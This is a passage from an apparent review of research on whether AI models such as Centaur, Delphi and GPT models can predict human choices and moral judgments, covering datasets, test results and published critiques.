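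The researchers tested Centaur on participants and tasks increasingly unlike those in its training data. The first test used the 10% of participants they had held out from each experiment. The second changed only the cover story. In one of the training experiments, participants chose spaceships that flew to planets with treasure, and in the test they chose magic carpets instead. The third changed a task's structure by adding another option to a two-option game. The fourth used questions in logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

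| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Older cognitive model | Centaur's typical gain over Llama in the probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 15% |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 13% |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 22% |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None | 31% |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers. The last column converts the difference between Centaur and Llama into a ratio. If Llama gave a typical response in the first test a probability of 56%, Centaur gave it 64%.

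In every experiment but one, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than older, specialized models such as prospect theory for gambles. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialized models. Researchers usually fit them to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Here each model had one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to a participant's earlier choices in the transcript.

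Binz and colleagues could estimate the ceiling for only two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between money now and more money later. Centaur did substantially better than the estimated ceiling in both. It could do so because the estimate assumed a model that treats each choice separately, while Centaur could use the person's earlier answers. When it had to predict each choice on its own, it only matched the specialized models, at roughly half of the ceiling. Much of Centaur's advantage on these two tasks therefore seems to come from information about the individual.

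Binz and colleagues ran six more tests on kinds of experiment that were not in the training data, including one on moral decisions from the Moral Machine. One can calculate the average gain over Llama from their test statistics, in standard deviations of the single-response scores. For new participants, the same calculation gives the 0.20 they report.

| Test | Gain over Llama (standard deviations) |
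|---|---|
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 0.49 |
| Economic games | 0.26 |
| Learning which natural objects earn rewards | 0.25 |
| Learning categories of natural objects | 0.19 |
| How likely people are to do everyday things | 0.06 |
| A long sequence of decisions | 0.03 (could be chance) |

Centaur's largest gain over Llama was on the moral test, so moral content doesn't seem to prevent what Centaur learned from carrying over. The large gain doesn't establish a good fit, though, because Llama may have predicted worse on this test to begin with. The test, the Moral Machine, is also a restricted task. The test on everyday behavior, which uses data from Singh, Richie and Bhatia, is the most open-ended of the six because nobody lists the factors that make a person likely to do one thing or another. The extra training helped very little there. Either Llama had already learned most of what there is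 to know about everyday behavior from ordinary text, or training on choices in laboratory games does little to improve predictions of it.

### Does Centaur use the task?

A model could predict choices well without using any information about the task. For example, a participant who has pressed the same key eight times in a row will probably press it again.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. They deleted the instructions in one condition and everything except the participant's choices in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time and ignore everything else. They argued that a model that understood the instructions should do no better than chance in the first two conditions and always answer "J" in the third.

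Centaur's predictions got worse in all three conditions, but they remained better than those of the older cognitive models in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were in the condition with only choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not really understand instructions.

The false instructions are weaker evidence than they may seem. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions. If the instructions say to answer "J" every time but the transcript shows a participant choosing sensibly between two keys, the best prediction is that the participant will keep ignoring the instructions. A person predicting the next response would probably disregard them too. The condition without instructions is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the rest of the transcript often makes the task clear. In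 a gardening task, for example, the transcript still describes the trees and the points each choice earned.

The results from prompts containing only a person's choices are harder to dismiss. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also found that Centaur could outperform the specialized models on some tasks even when the prompt left out the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices.

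A much wider test suggests that these results don't hold for most experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and ran eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the transcripts missing. They measured how much of each model's improvement over chance survived:

retention = (chance score − score with parts missing) / (chance score − score with the full transcript)

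Suppose a model scores 0.49 on a two-way choice, where chance is 0.69. If its score without the instructions is 0.52, its retention is (0.69 − 0.52) / (0.69 − 0.49) = 0.17 / 0.20, or 85%.

On average, the models kept 84% of their improvement without the instructions, which is broadly consistent with Liu and Ding's results. Next, Oh and Gobet cut the instructions to a list of the possible responses and replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". Retention fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing, and to −26% when only the choices were left. Choice history was enough on the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

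These figures may exaggerate how much the models depend on the details. Transcripts full of vague phrases look unlike anything in the training data, and a model that does worse than guessing is making confident mistakes, not just lacking information. The tests also used smaller models trained similarly to Centaur, not Centaur itself. Still, models that mainly continue a pattern of key presses could not easily produce such results.

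Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, which showed that the models had learned in which of two tasks the order matters. Shuffling had almost no effect on the predictions when people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, a task in which the order carries no information. It had a clear effect when each offer of money depended on the answer to the previous one.

Other critics accept the predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks basic human cognitive limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. If these critics are right, Centaur could still predict well, but there would be no particular reason to trust it on a new kind of task.

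### New experiments and simulated participants

Oh and Gobet's models had much more difficulty with new tasks than with familiar ones. On familiar experiments, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if it had enough adjustable parameters in training. All fourteen trained models did better on these experiments than the best untrained model, which had 14 billion parameters, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Larger models also had a clear advantage on the new experiments, which they had mostly lost on the familiar ones.

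The team that built Centaur has since tested it on a larger dataset. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On Psych-201 tasks that were not in Centaur's training data, Centaur outperformed the model it started from by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is compatible with Oh and Gobet's result, because they compared small models trained on human choices with a larger model that had no such training. Training on human choices seems to help with new experiments, but it can't make up for everything that a small model lacks.

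The researchers also used the new collection to test whether personal information helps. Before each transcript, they added the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have made the other facts redundant. Even so, the result agrees with the mega-study, where hundreds of answers about other subjects added little to a few demographic facts.

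Their main finding is that the further training that turns language models into helpful assistants makes them worse at predicting people, which may help explain why twins do poorly. The loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, and it was larger in recent models than in older ones. The original *Twin-2K-500* twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an assistant of this kind. But the losses are too small to suggest that a different model would raise a correlation of 0.20 close to the ceiling.

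Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a participant from start to finish. In one of Namazova and colleagues' tests, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the payout rates swap. People usually stay with the machine they chose last, so a model that always predicts a repeat will be right on most rounds. But the same model never switches machines when it plays by itself. Centaur predicted simulated players' choices on this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

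The evidence on a second task is mixed. In the *horizon task*, people explore the less familiar slot machine more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues later found that its behavior hardly changed with the number of rounds left, so a model can match people's average score without reproducing the effect the task was designed to measure.

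Centaur may still be useful for trying out ideas. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories of choice from experiments on Centaur, with 25 simulated participants in each. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories can generalize to humans. That would require Centaur to be right only about the patterns the theories use.

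### Does openness lower the fit?

Centaur covers a wide range of tasks, but most of them are restricted. For example, the instructions name two slot machines or two lotteries, and the participant presses one of two keys. When the story changes from spaceships to magic carpets, the model has to recognize a familiar problem under a new description. It doesn't have to work out which of many unlisted facts a person will care about, as it would to predict how someone judges the friend who broke her promise. The digital twins and Centaur's small gain on everyday behavior are therefore better evidence of how well models predict judgments in open-ended tasks.

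On new questions, the twins' correlation with their human counterparts was about 0.20, while equations matched expert judges at about 0.80. The contrast is much less stark than it looks, partly because the equations' correlations are across many cases for one judge, while the twins' are across many people for one question. The mega-study's results differ from Park and colleagues' in the same way. Researchers also fit each equation to dozens of a judge's ratings of the same kind of case, while the twins had no earlier answers to the kind of question they faced.

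That second difference may matter more than the number of possible cues. In the lottery data that Fudenberg and colleagues analyzed, grouping people by five of their earlier answers seemed to improve predictions considerably, because those answers were also about lotteries. In the mega-study, over 500 answers on other subjects barely improved accuracy. Researchers can easily collect relevant answers in a restricted domain, where every case has the same form, but in an open-ended domain it is often unclear which earlier answers are relevant to a new case.

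Individual judgments therefore seem harder to predict in open-ended tasks, even when they have no moral content. The evidence is less clear for group averages. The twins' averages were often wrong, but nobody has run the same comparison on a matching set of restricted questions. So if a model can't predict who will forgive the friend for breaking her promise, the reason may have nothing to do with morality, since the same model might be just as bad at predicting who will buy a new toothpaste.

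## Can a model learn verdicts on everyday moral situations?

The neural network that predicted Moral Machine decisions received each dilemma as 42 numbers, each representing a fact that the website's designers had chosen. For an everyday situation such as "I promised to help a friend move house and never turned up", a model must predict from the sentence alone whether people will call the conduct wrong.

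In most research of this kind, the model still picks its answer from a short fixed list, such as "wrong" and "okay". To learn the task, it needs many situations labeled with people's verdicts, and how researchers collect these greatly affects how well the model seems to do.

### Where the situations and verdicts come from

*Scruples* takes its anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote in the comments to blame the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or to ask for more information. One poster told an insurance salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesman.

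The collection has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 votes, with a median of eight votes per anecdote. The researchers removed deleted and very short posts but kept anecdotes that divided the voters, along with the number of votes for each answer. They also made 10,000 random pairs of actions from the anecdotes' titles and had five paid crowd workers say which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to quiet their toddler in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

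*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) also draws on the forum, but it collects *rules of thumb* instead of votes. Crowd workers wrote short rules that join an action to a judgment of it, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". One person can hold conflicting rules about the same situation, and the format allows for this. But *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that many situations have only a few rules, most of which support one side, so the researchers had to create the opposing rules themselves. A dataset can therefore fail to capture disagreement, even if no one deletes the disputed cases, because too few people judged each case.

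*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a third dataset, ETHICS, to test whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. Some of the material came from crowd workers and some from Reddit. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the scenarios as "clear cut", each labeled ethical or unethical. Such a dataset leaves out situations that split people evenly.

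In all three datasets, the person describing the situation has already done part of the judge's work. A forum user decides which facts to tell, and a crowd worker who writes "not helping a friend move because I was in hospital" has already identified the fact that decides the verdict. In Simon's terms, the writer has partly structured the problem.

### How Delphi turns a question into an answer

The best-known attempt to learn from such data is Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the model in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and released it with a public website where anyone could ask it about a situation. Their revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), adds newer language models to the comparison.

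Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from *Social Chemistry 101* and only 21,000 from ETHICS. Another 144,000 come from short stories in which crowd workers described a moral and an immoral action, and 28,000 from social media posts that workers had checked for offensive content. Delphi also learned from the *Scruples* pairs to compare two actions. Its training data did not include the *Scruples* anecdotes, with their divided votes.

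The 1.7 million items came from a smaller number of human judgments, because the researchers used templates to turn one judgment into several items. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement to agree with, then changed "kind" to "rude" to make a statement to reject. They also rewrote situations as questions, combined actions with different amounts of context, and varied the punctuation and grammar so that Delphi could handle untidy input.

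The researchers started with T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They used a version that had further training on common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. Judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for instance, requires knowledge of electric shocks. The researchers then trained this version on the Norm Bank to produce the recorded answer to each item.

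When someone enters a situation, Delphi labels it good, bad or *discretionary* (up to the individual) and generates a short phrase. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license", the phrase is "it is irresponsible". If the input is a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", Delphi generates "agree" or "disagree" instead, with a phrase such as "no, women can".

| Model | Agreement on held-out items |
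|---|---|
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

The comparison models, GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), are now old, so readers can infer little from the table about how a current language model would score.

The comparison was also uneven at the time, because Delphi had trained on a huge number of items in exactly this format, while GPT-4 had to answer without seeing any. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 percentage points, which suggests that many of its errors came from unfamiliarity with the format and conventions of the answers. With only 0.1% of its moral training items, or roughly 1,700, Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatically scored test, compared with 93.2% for the full set. Either the underlying model had already learned most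 of these norms from ordinary text, or most of the items are easy.

The 92.8% also comes from a lenient test. Jiang and colleagues describe it as agreement with crowd workers' labels, but in their account of the method, three workers voted on whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. An answer can be plausible without being the one a worker would have given. "It's rude" and "it's okay" might both pass as verdicts on ignoring a friend's phone call. The automatic scoring is also lenient. It merges "good" with "discretionary", so a model isn't penalized for failing to distinguish what people praise from what they merely allow.

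### Adding context to an act

A model could do well on short phrases by learning which words usually go with blame. To see whether Delphi does more than this, the researchers took simple acts and added details that ought to change the verdict. Jiang and colleagues give many examples in the preprint. Some of them, slightly reworded, are:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a friend's phone call | It's rude |
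| Ignoring a friend's phone call just after the two of you have fought | It's reasonable |
| Ignoring a friend's phone call while you are at work | It's okay |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | It's rude |
| Late-night mowing if you live in the middle of nowhere | It's okay |
| Mowing with a machine stolen from a neighbor | It's rude |

The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind and compared Delphi's answers with people's. When a detail made people's verdict harsher or more lenient, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction every time. It matched both the direction and the size of the change in 74.5% of cases. With the stolen mower, Delphi got only the direction right. Its answer is harsher than for ordinary mowing but the same as for mowing at night, and most people would presumably think theft is worse than noise.

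Delphi's ability to respond to any detail in the text is an advance on the equations that imitate clinicians, which can use only the facts they have terms for. Meehl's formula, for example, had no term for a broken leg.

The researchers wrote the relevant details into these 259 situations and seldom added irrelevant ones. A reader who sees "if you live in the middle of nowhere" after "mowing the lawn late at night" can guess that the remoteness matters, since there is no other reason to mention it. The test shows that Delphi can use a relevant fact when it appears almost alone, but it doesn't test whether Delphi can find that fact among forty others in a long story.

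### Mistakes that people rarely make

Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi sometimes misjudges trade-offs that almost anyone would get right, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". This is probably because Delphi has learned from many everyday cases in which a good purpose excuses a doubtful act, but from very few about atrocities, since people don't ask forums about those. The researchers say that the Norm Bank has too few trade-offs of this kind. They later built a version that combines Delphi with explicit moral rules.

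Delphi's predictions about other cultures are only sometimes accurate. It correctly predicts that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also predicts that eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "is normal", although many people there find it unclean and offensive.

To test Delphi for prejudice, the researchers combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever Delphi failed to affirm a right, which happened on 1.3% of the sentences. The error rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

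Some of these errors may be due to the wording. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can describe how things are or how they should be. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the error rate fell to 0.2%. Further training on about 78,000 queries from the public website, with answers that crowd workers had corrected, reduced the error rate to 0.7% for "have" and 0.1% for "should have". Still, a low error rate here is weak evidence of moral understanding, because a model that agreed with every sentence of this form would make no errors.

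Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi on materials that psychologists had written for people. Sixteen of the vignettes describe behavior that is odd but harmless, like putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People rated such behavior 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi judged 11 of the 16 to be wrong and none to be discretionary. It did better on sacrificial dilemmas, where, like many people, it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar to save five people but not of pushing a man in front of it.

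Delphi also gave contradictory answers when the wording changed slightly. It disagreed both with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society and with the statement that such an action may be wrong. Boerstler's kidney study found that people contradict themselves too, but they would rarely do so on two such similar statements.

### Stories that divide people

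The anecdotes in *Scruples* are a harder test than Delphi's short phrases. They average around 400 words and punctuation marks and involve several people and actions. Voters also often disagree about them, so the researchers had to estimate how well any model could do before they could measure how far their own fell short.

Nobody knows the true split of opinion on an anecdote. Suppose 60% of all forum users would blame the author, but only seven of them vote. There is a 29% chance that most of those seven will blame somebody else. Even an "oracle" that is given the true split and predicts the most popular answer will therefore match the recorded majority on only 71% of such anecdotes.

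The researchers estimated the oracle's score in three steps:

1. They used the votes on all the anecdotes to work out how common different splits are, such as near-unanimity or an even division. They described these with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to assign probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one.
2. For each anecdote, they combined this general pattern with the anecdote's own votes. Seven votes out of seven might then suggest a true share of around 90%, not 100%.
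3. They calculated the score an oracle would get for each plausible split, and averaged these scores according to how likely each split was.

In a simulation of the anecdotes, where the researchers knew the true splits, the estimate was within 1% of the oracle's actual score.

The table reports F1 and cross-entropy. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of that answer's cases it finds. The researchers averaged F1 over the possible answers, so a rare answer like "need more information" counts as much as a common one. Cross-entropy is the score used for Centaur, and lower is better.

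| | Anecdotes (five answers) | Pairs of actions (two answers) |
|---|---|---|
| F1: best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| F1: human | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| F1: oracle | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| Cross-entropy: best model | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Cross-entropy: oracle | 0.742 | 0.498 |

The human score was well below the oracle's on the anecdotes, partly because people struggle to guess how a whole community will divide. On the pairs, the best model came close to the human score.

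Cross-entropy gives a rough estimate of completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that a model delivers. Always predicting the overall shares of the five answers (54% for the other person, 30% for the author and so on), without reading the anecdotes, would score about 1.13. The best model achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, (1.13 − 1.03) / (1.13 − 0.74). On the pairs, a coin toss scores 0.693, so the best model achieved about 65%. For comparison, the hybrid choice model achieved at least 84% on the Moral Machine, though on a different measure.

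*Scruples* suggests that the models had learned basic ethical judgments but could not follow complex stories, which would explain the gap between a quarter and 65%. Moral content can't explain it, because both tasks are moral and the actions in the pairs come from the anecdotes. Results with a very simple model, logistic regression on single words and short phrases, support the paper's explanation. The model reached an F1 of 0.643 on the pairs, where verbs such as "ruining" and "lying" are strong clues to the answer, but only 0.192 on the anecdotes, about the same as choosing answers at random in proportion to how common they are.

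These models are also old. The best one was based on RoBERTa, which dates from 2019 and is far smaller than Delphi. The result is therefore better evidence of what makes the task hard than of how well a model could do today.

### What happens when disputed cases are left out

Restricting the dataset to clear cases would have hidden most of this difficulty. Suppose 95% of people share the majority's verdict on each of 60 situations, and 60% do on each of another 40. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will match individuals 81% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6). Without the 40 disputed situations, the same model scores 95%, though it hasn't learned anything more.

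Real models gain even more from this, since they are also less likely to know the majority's answer when opinion is close. A model can therefore score high on ETHICS or the Norm Bank and still do poorly on the situations people argue about. The size of the effect can't be estimated from Delphi's 92.8% and the 0.305 for *Scruples*, because the models, texts and measures all differ. To measure it, researchers would have to run one model on the same kind of story and report its results separately for each level of agreement.

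A model trained without disputed cases also can't learn which cases are disputed. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 50%, this could mean that people are evenly divided, or that they all agree but the model can't predict their verdict. *Scruples* separates the two by changing the last step of its models so that they predict a range of possible splits. The range is narrow and centered on one half when a model is confident that people are evenly divided, and wide when it is uncertain. Learning to do this requires data that include divided votes.

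### Whose verdicts, and for what purpose?

Talat and colleagues object to any attempt to predict moral judgments from text, and Delphi is their main example. They argue that even a perfect model could only mimic the population that supplied the judgments, as it was at the time. The crowd workers were overwhelmingly white and American in the source datasets that report their demographics.

They also object to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average comes close to the truth because the ox has an actual weight, which judgment researchers call a criterion. A moral question has no such criterion, so the average verdict only summarizes people's opinions. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those views. Societies change their moral views through debate and dissent, as they did about slavery,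 and an average of present opinion leaves no room for either.

Fraser and colleagues found signs that Delphi reflects the views of a particular group. On questionnaires about moral values, its answers gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, a pattern typical of young, liberal, educated Westerners. An early version responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and a later one with "it's acceptable". Neither answer reflects the division in American opinion. In a 2021 poll, 59% thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal.

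The other main criticism is that Delphi's predictions act as prescriptions. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgment is by nature a claim about how people ought to act, so a system that outputs "it's wrong" creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intend. They add that the dataset's diversity then makes no sense, because conflicting verdicts are expected in a description of a population but are a flaw in a set of instructions.

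In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that their data come from a narrow group, say that releasing the judgments does not mean endorsing them, and state that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend learning from examples because, they argue, writing down moral principles for a machine would give researchers' own values even more influence. To correct shared prejudices, they propose adding top-down principles of justice, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They also cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between different societies' moral systems, so there may be widely shared judgments for a model to learn.

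That last point answers the claim that there is nothing general to learn, but not the objection about averaging, because agreement about murder does not settle what a model should predict about abortion. Whether the model is open to the charge of prescribing seems to depend largely on what it outputs. "It's wrong" reads as an instruction, while "about 70% of these crowd workers would call this wrong" reads as a report. The *Scruples* models already predict shares of this kind.

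Talat and colleagues also complain that Delphi's data mix moral verdicts with other kinds, and this complaint matters more for the narrower aim of reproducing people's judgments. For example, Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "it's bad", which is advice about health. Jiang and colleagues reply that they included all kinds of social norms on purpose, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral and merely conventional norms. But the people in the ketchup study readily drew a line in practice, so a model that labels ketchup on a salad wrong mispredicts their judgments, whether or not philosophers can define that line.

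## Do general language models match people's moral judgments on new cases?

Delphi learned from 1.7 million recorded judgments before Jiang and colleagues tested it. General language models such as GPT-5 receive no special training of this kind, and researchers just ask them about a case. They can ask for the model's own judgment ("How wrong is this?") or for a prediction of people's judgments ("How wrong would people say this is?"). Most studies ask only for the model's own judgment and then compare it with people's. A mismatch in such a study could mean that the model can't predict people's judgments, but the model may also be able to predict them and have given a different judgment of its own.

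### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known result comes from a short 2023 article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They took 464 brief scenarios from five psychology papers, about acts such as being rude to a waiter or saving someone from a car. They gave GPT-3.5 a few rated examples, then had it rate each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated 0.95 with people's average ratings.

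A correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. When the scenarios include both rescues and cruelty, a model can achieve a high correlation largely by telling good acts from bad ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives people's average ratings for 30 of the 464 scenarios. People rated 16 of these acts as good and 14 as bad, and every average was at least 1.96 points from zero. A rule that gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would correlate 0.99 with these averages, though it would treat shaking a baby and copying an exam answer as equally wrong. The rule would probably do worse on the full set if it includes more acts near the middle of the scale.

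A correlation also ignores how extreme the ratings are. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, rated stray-cat traps −3.96, while people rated them −2.78. Most of its other ratings were also more extreme than people's, yet the two sets of ratings still had a correlation of 0.99 across the 30 scenarios.

Averages also don't show how much people disagree. On a typical scenario, people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. GPT-4o-mini rated each scenario ten times, and its ratings had a standard deviation below 0.3 on 29 of the 30 scenarios. Dillion and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a language model can act as only a single participant and tends to reduce many opinions to the most common one.

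They also found that GPT-3.5's judgments differed from people's when considerations compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suggest that moral judgment may be fairly easy to predict when a scenario clearly includes an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim.

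The scenarios came from published papers, so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them in training. The researchers gave the model the openings of scenarios and concluded from its continuations that it had not simply memorized them. This makes word-for-word recall less likely, but the model could also have learned from similar scenarios or from discussions of them, so new scenarios are a better test.

### Small changes of wording

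Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of each of the 30 scenarios by altering only a few words. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions. They then collected ratings from four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, the version of that Llama model trained on psychology experiments.

| Original act, then reworded act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
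|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, then rightfully convicted ones | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner, then for its key | 3.36, then −0.47 | 3.64, then 3.74 |
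| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor, then on an elderly mosquito | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |

Rewording the scenarios moved people's average judgment from one side of zero to the other in eight of 30 cases, but never did so for GPT-4o-mini. The model's correlation with people fell from 0.99 on the original versions to 0.53 on the reworded ones. This is barely higher than the correlation of about 0.52 from a rule that kept the original's +1 or −1 and ignored the new words.

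The other models' ratings changed more, but still less than people's. People's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and about 1.2 for both Llama and Centaur. Centaur's extra training didn't help here, as its ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.64 for Llama's.

Part of the fall in correlation is statistical. Most of the reworded acts are neither very good nor very bad, so people's average ratings vary less across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points instead of 2.9. This smaller spread would lower the correlation even if the model's errors had stayed the same size. But GPT-4o-mini's average error also grew, from 0.9 points to 2.8.

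Several of the new scenarios are also very odd, such as the one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. The instructions warned both people and models that strange wording was intentional, but people may still have missed some changes. On average, they rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76, which is fairly good.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, argue that this oddness explains much of the result. Three of them also wrote the 2023 article. They took 72 of the original scenarios and wrote new versions that made sense but changed the harm or help done, the vulnerability of the person affected, or the intention behind the act. The scenarios were rated by 727 Americans and four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

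The models' judgments correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 on the original versions and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. Their average error was 0.08 points larger on the new versions, a difference that could be due to chance. The new versions had never been published, so memorization is a less likely explanation for the high correlations.

The same models did much worse on Schröder's rewordings, where their error grew by 1.08 points. People found these scenarios more confusing and disagreed about them more. When Dillion and colleagues adjusted for both, the increase fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant.

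This support is weaker than it may seem, because with only 30 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the adjusted gap could be zero or as large as the original one. The adjustment may also remove too much of the gap. People tend to disagree about acts that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and a model that can only sort good from bad will fail on those same acts. The 2025 test probably exaggerated how badly models handle ordinary rewording, but it did find real errors on some perfectly clear sentences, such as those about traps for rats and a campaign to free people who are guilty.

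### Asking what people would say

A common way to simulate a population is to ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat each answer as a different person's. The low variation in GPT-4o-mini's ratings suggests why this works badly. A model can give nearly the same rating every time even when it contains information about how much people disagree.

To estimate the spread of people's answers, Dillion and colleagues asked models directly how people would respond. In one method, the model estimates what share of people would choose each rating from −4 to 4. In another, it estimates the average and standard deviation of the ratings, and the researchers fit a bell curve to these, cut off at the ends of the scale. A third method averages the two results. These methods generally came closer to the real spread of answers than asking the same question 500 times. The first and third methods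 worked best for GPT-5, while GPT-3.5 was poor at estimating shares and did better with the bell curve.

The researchers also asked the models to predict average answers to an international survey on family and gender roles. The answers came from 32 countries and became public only after the models' training had ended. Across questions and countries, the predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for a Llama model. The drop from 0.97 shows how much the correlation depends on the choice of questions. It doesn't show that the predictions were far off, since average opinions on family life probably differ less than ratings of rescue and cruelty do. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States and least accurate for Japan.

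Individuals were harder to predict. When the Llama model was given a participant's age, sex, country, education, job status, religion and type of neighborhood, its answers correlated 0.28 with the participant's own. Even this figure overstates how well the model predicted individuals, because part of the correlation comes from differences between questions, as in Park and colleagues' study.

A model can also match people's average verdicts while getting related judgments wrong. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models the profiles of simulated participants and a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated the physician's character and motives, and the researchers compared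 these ratings with those of real participants.

In the main comparison, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated 0.90 to 0.95 with people's. This is weak evidence that the models match people's judgments, because a correlation across only four points can be high by chance or despite a large error. For example, one small Llama model had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost the same.

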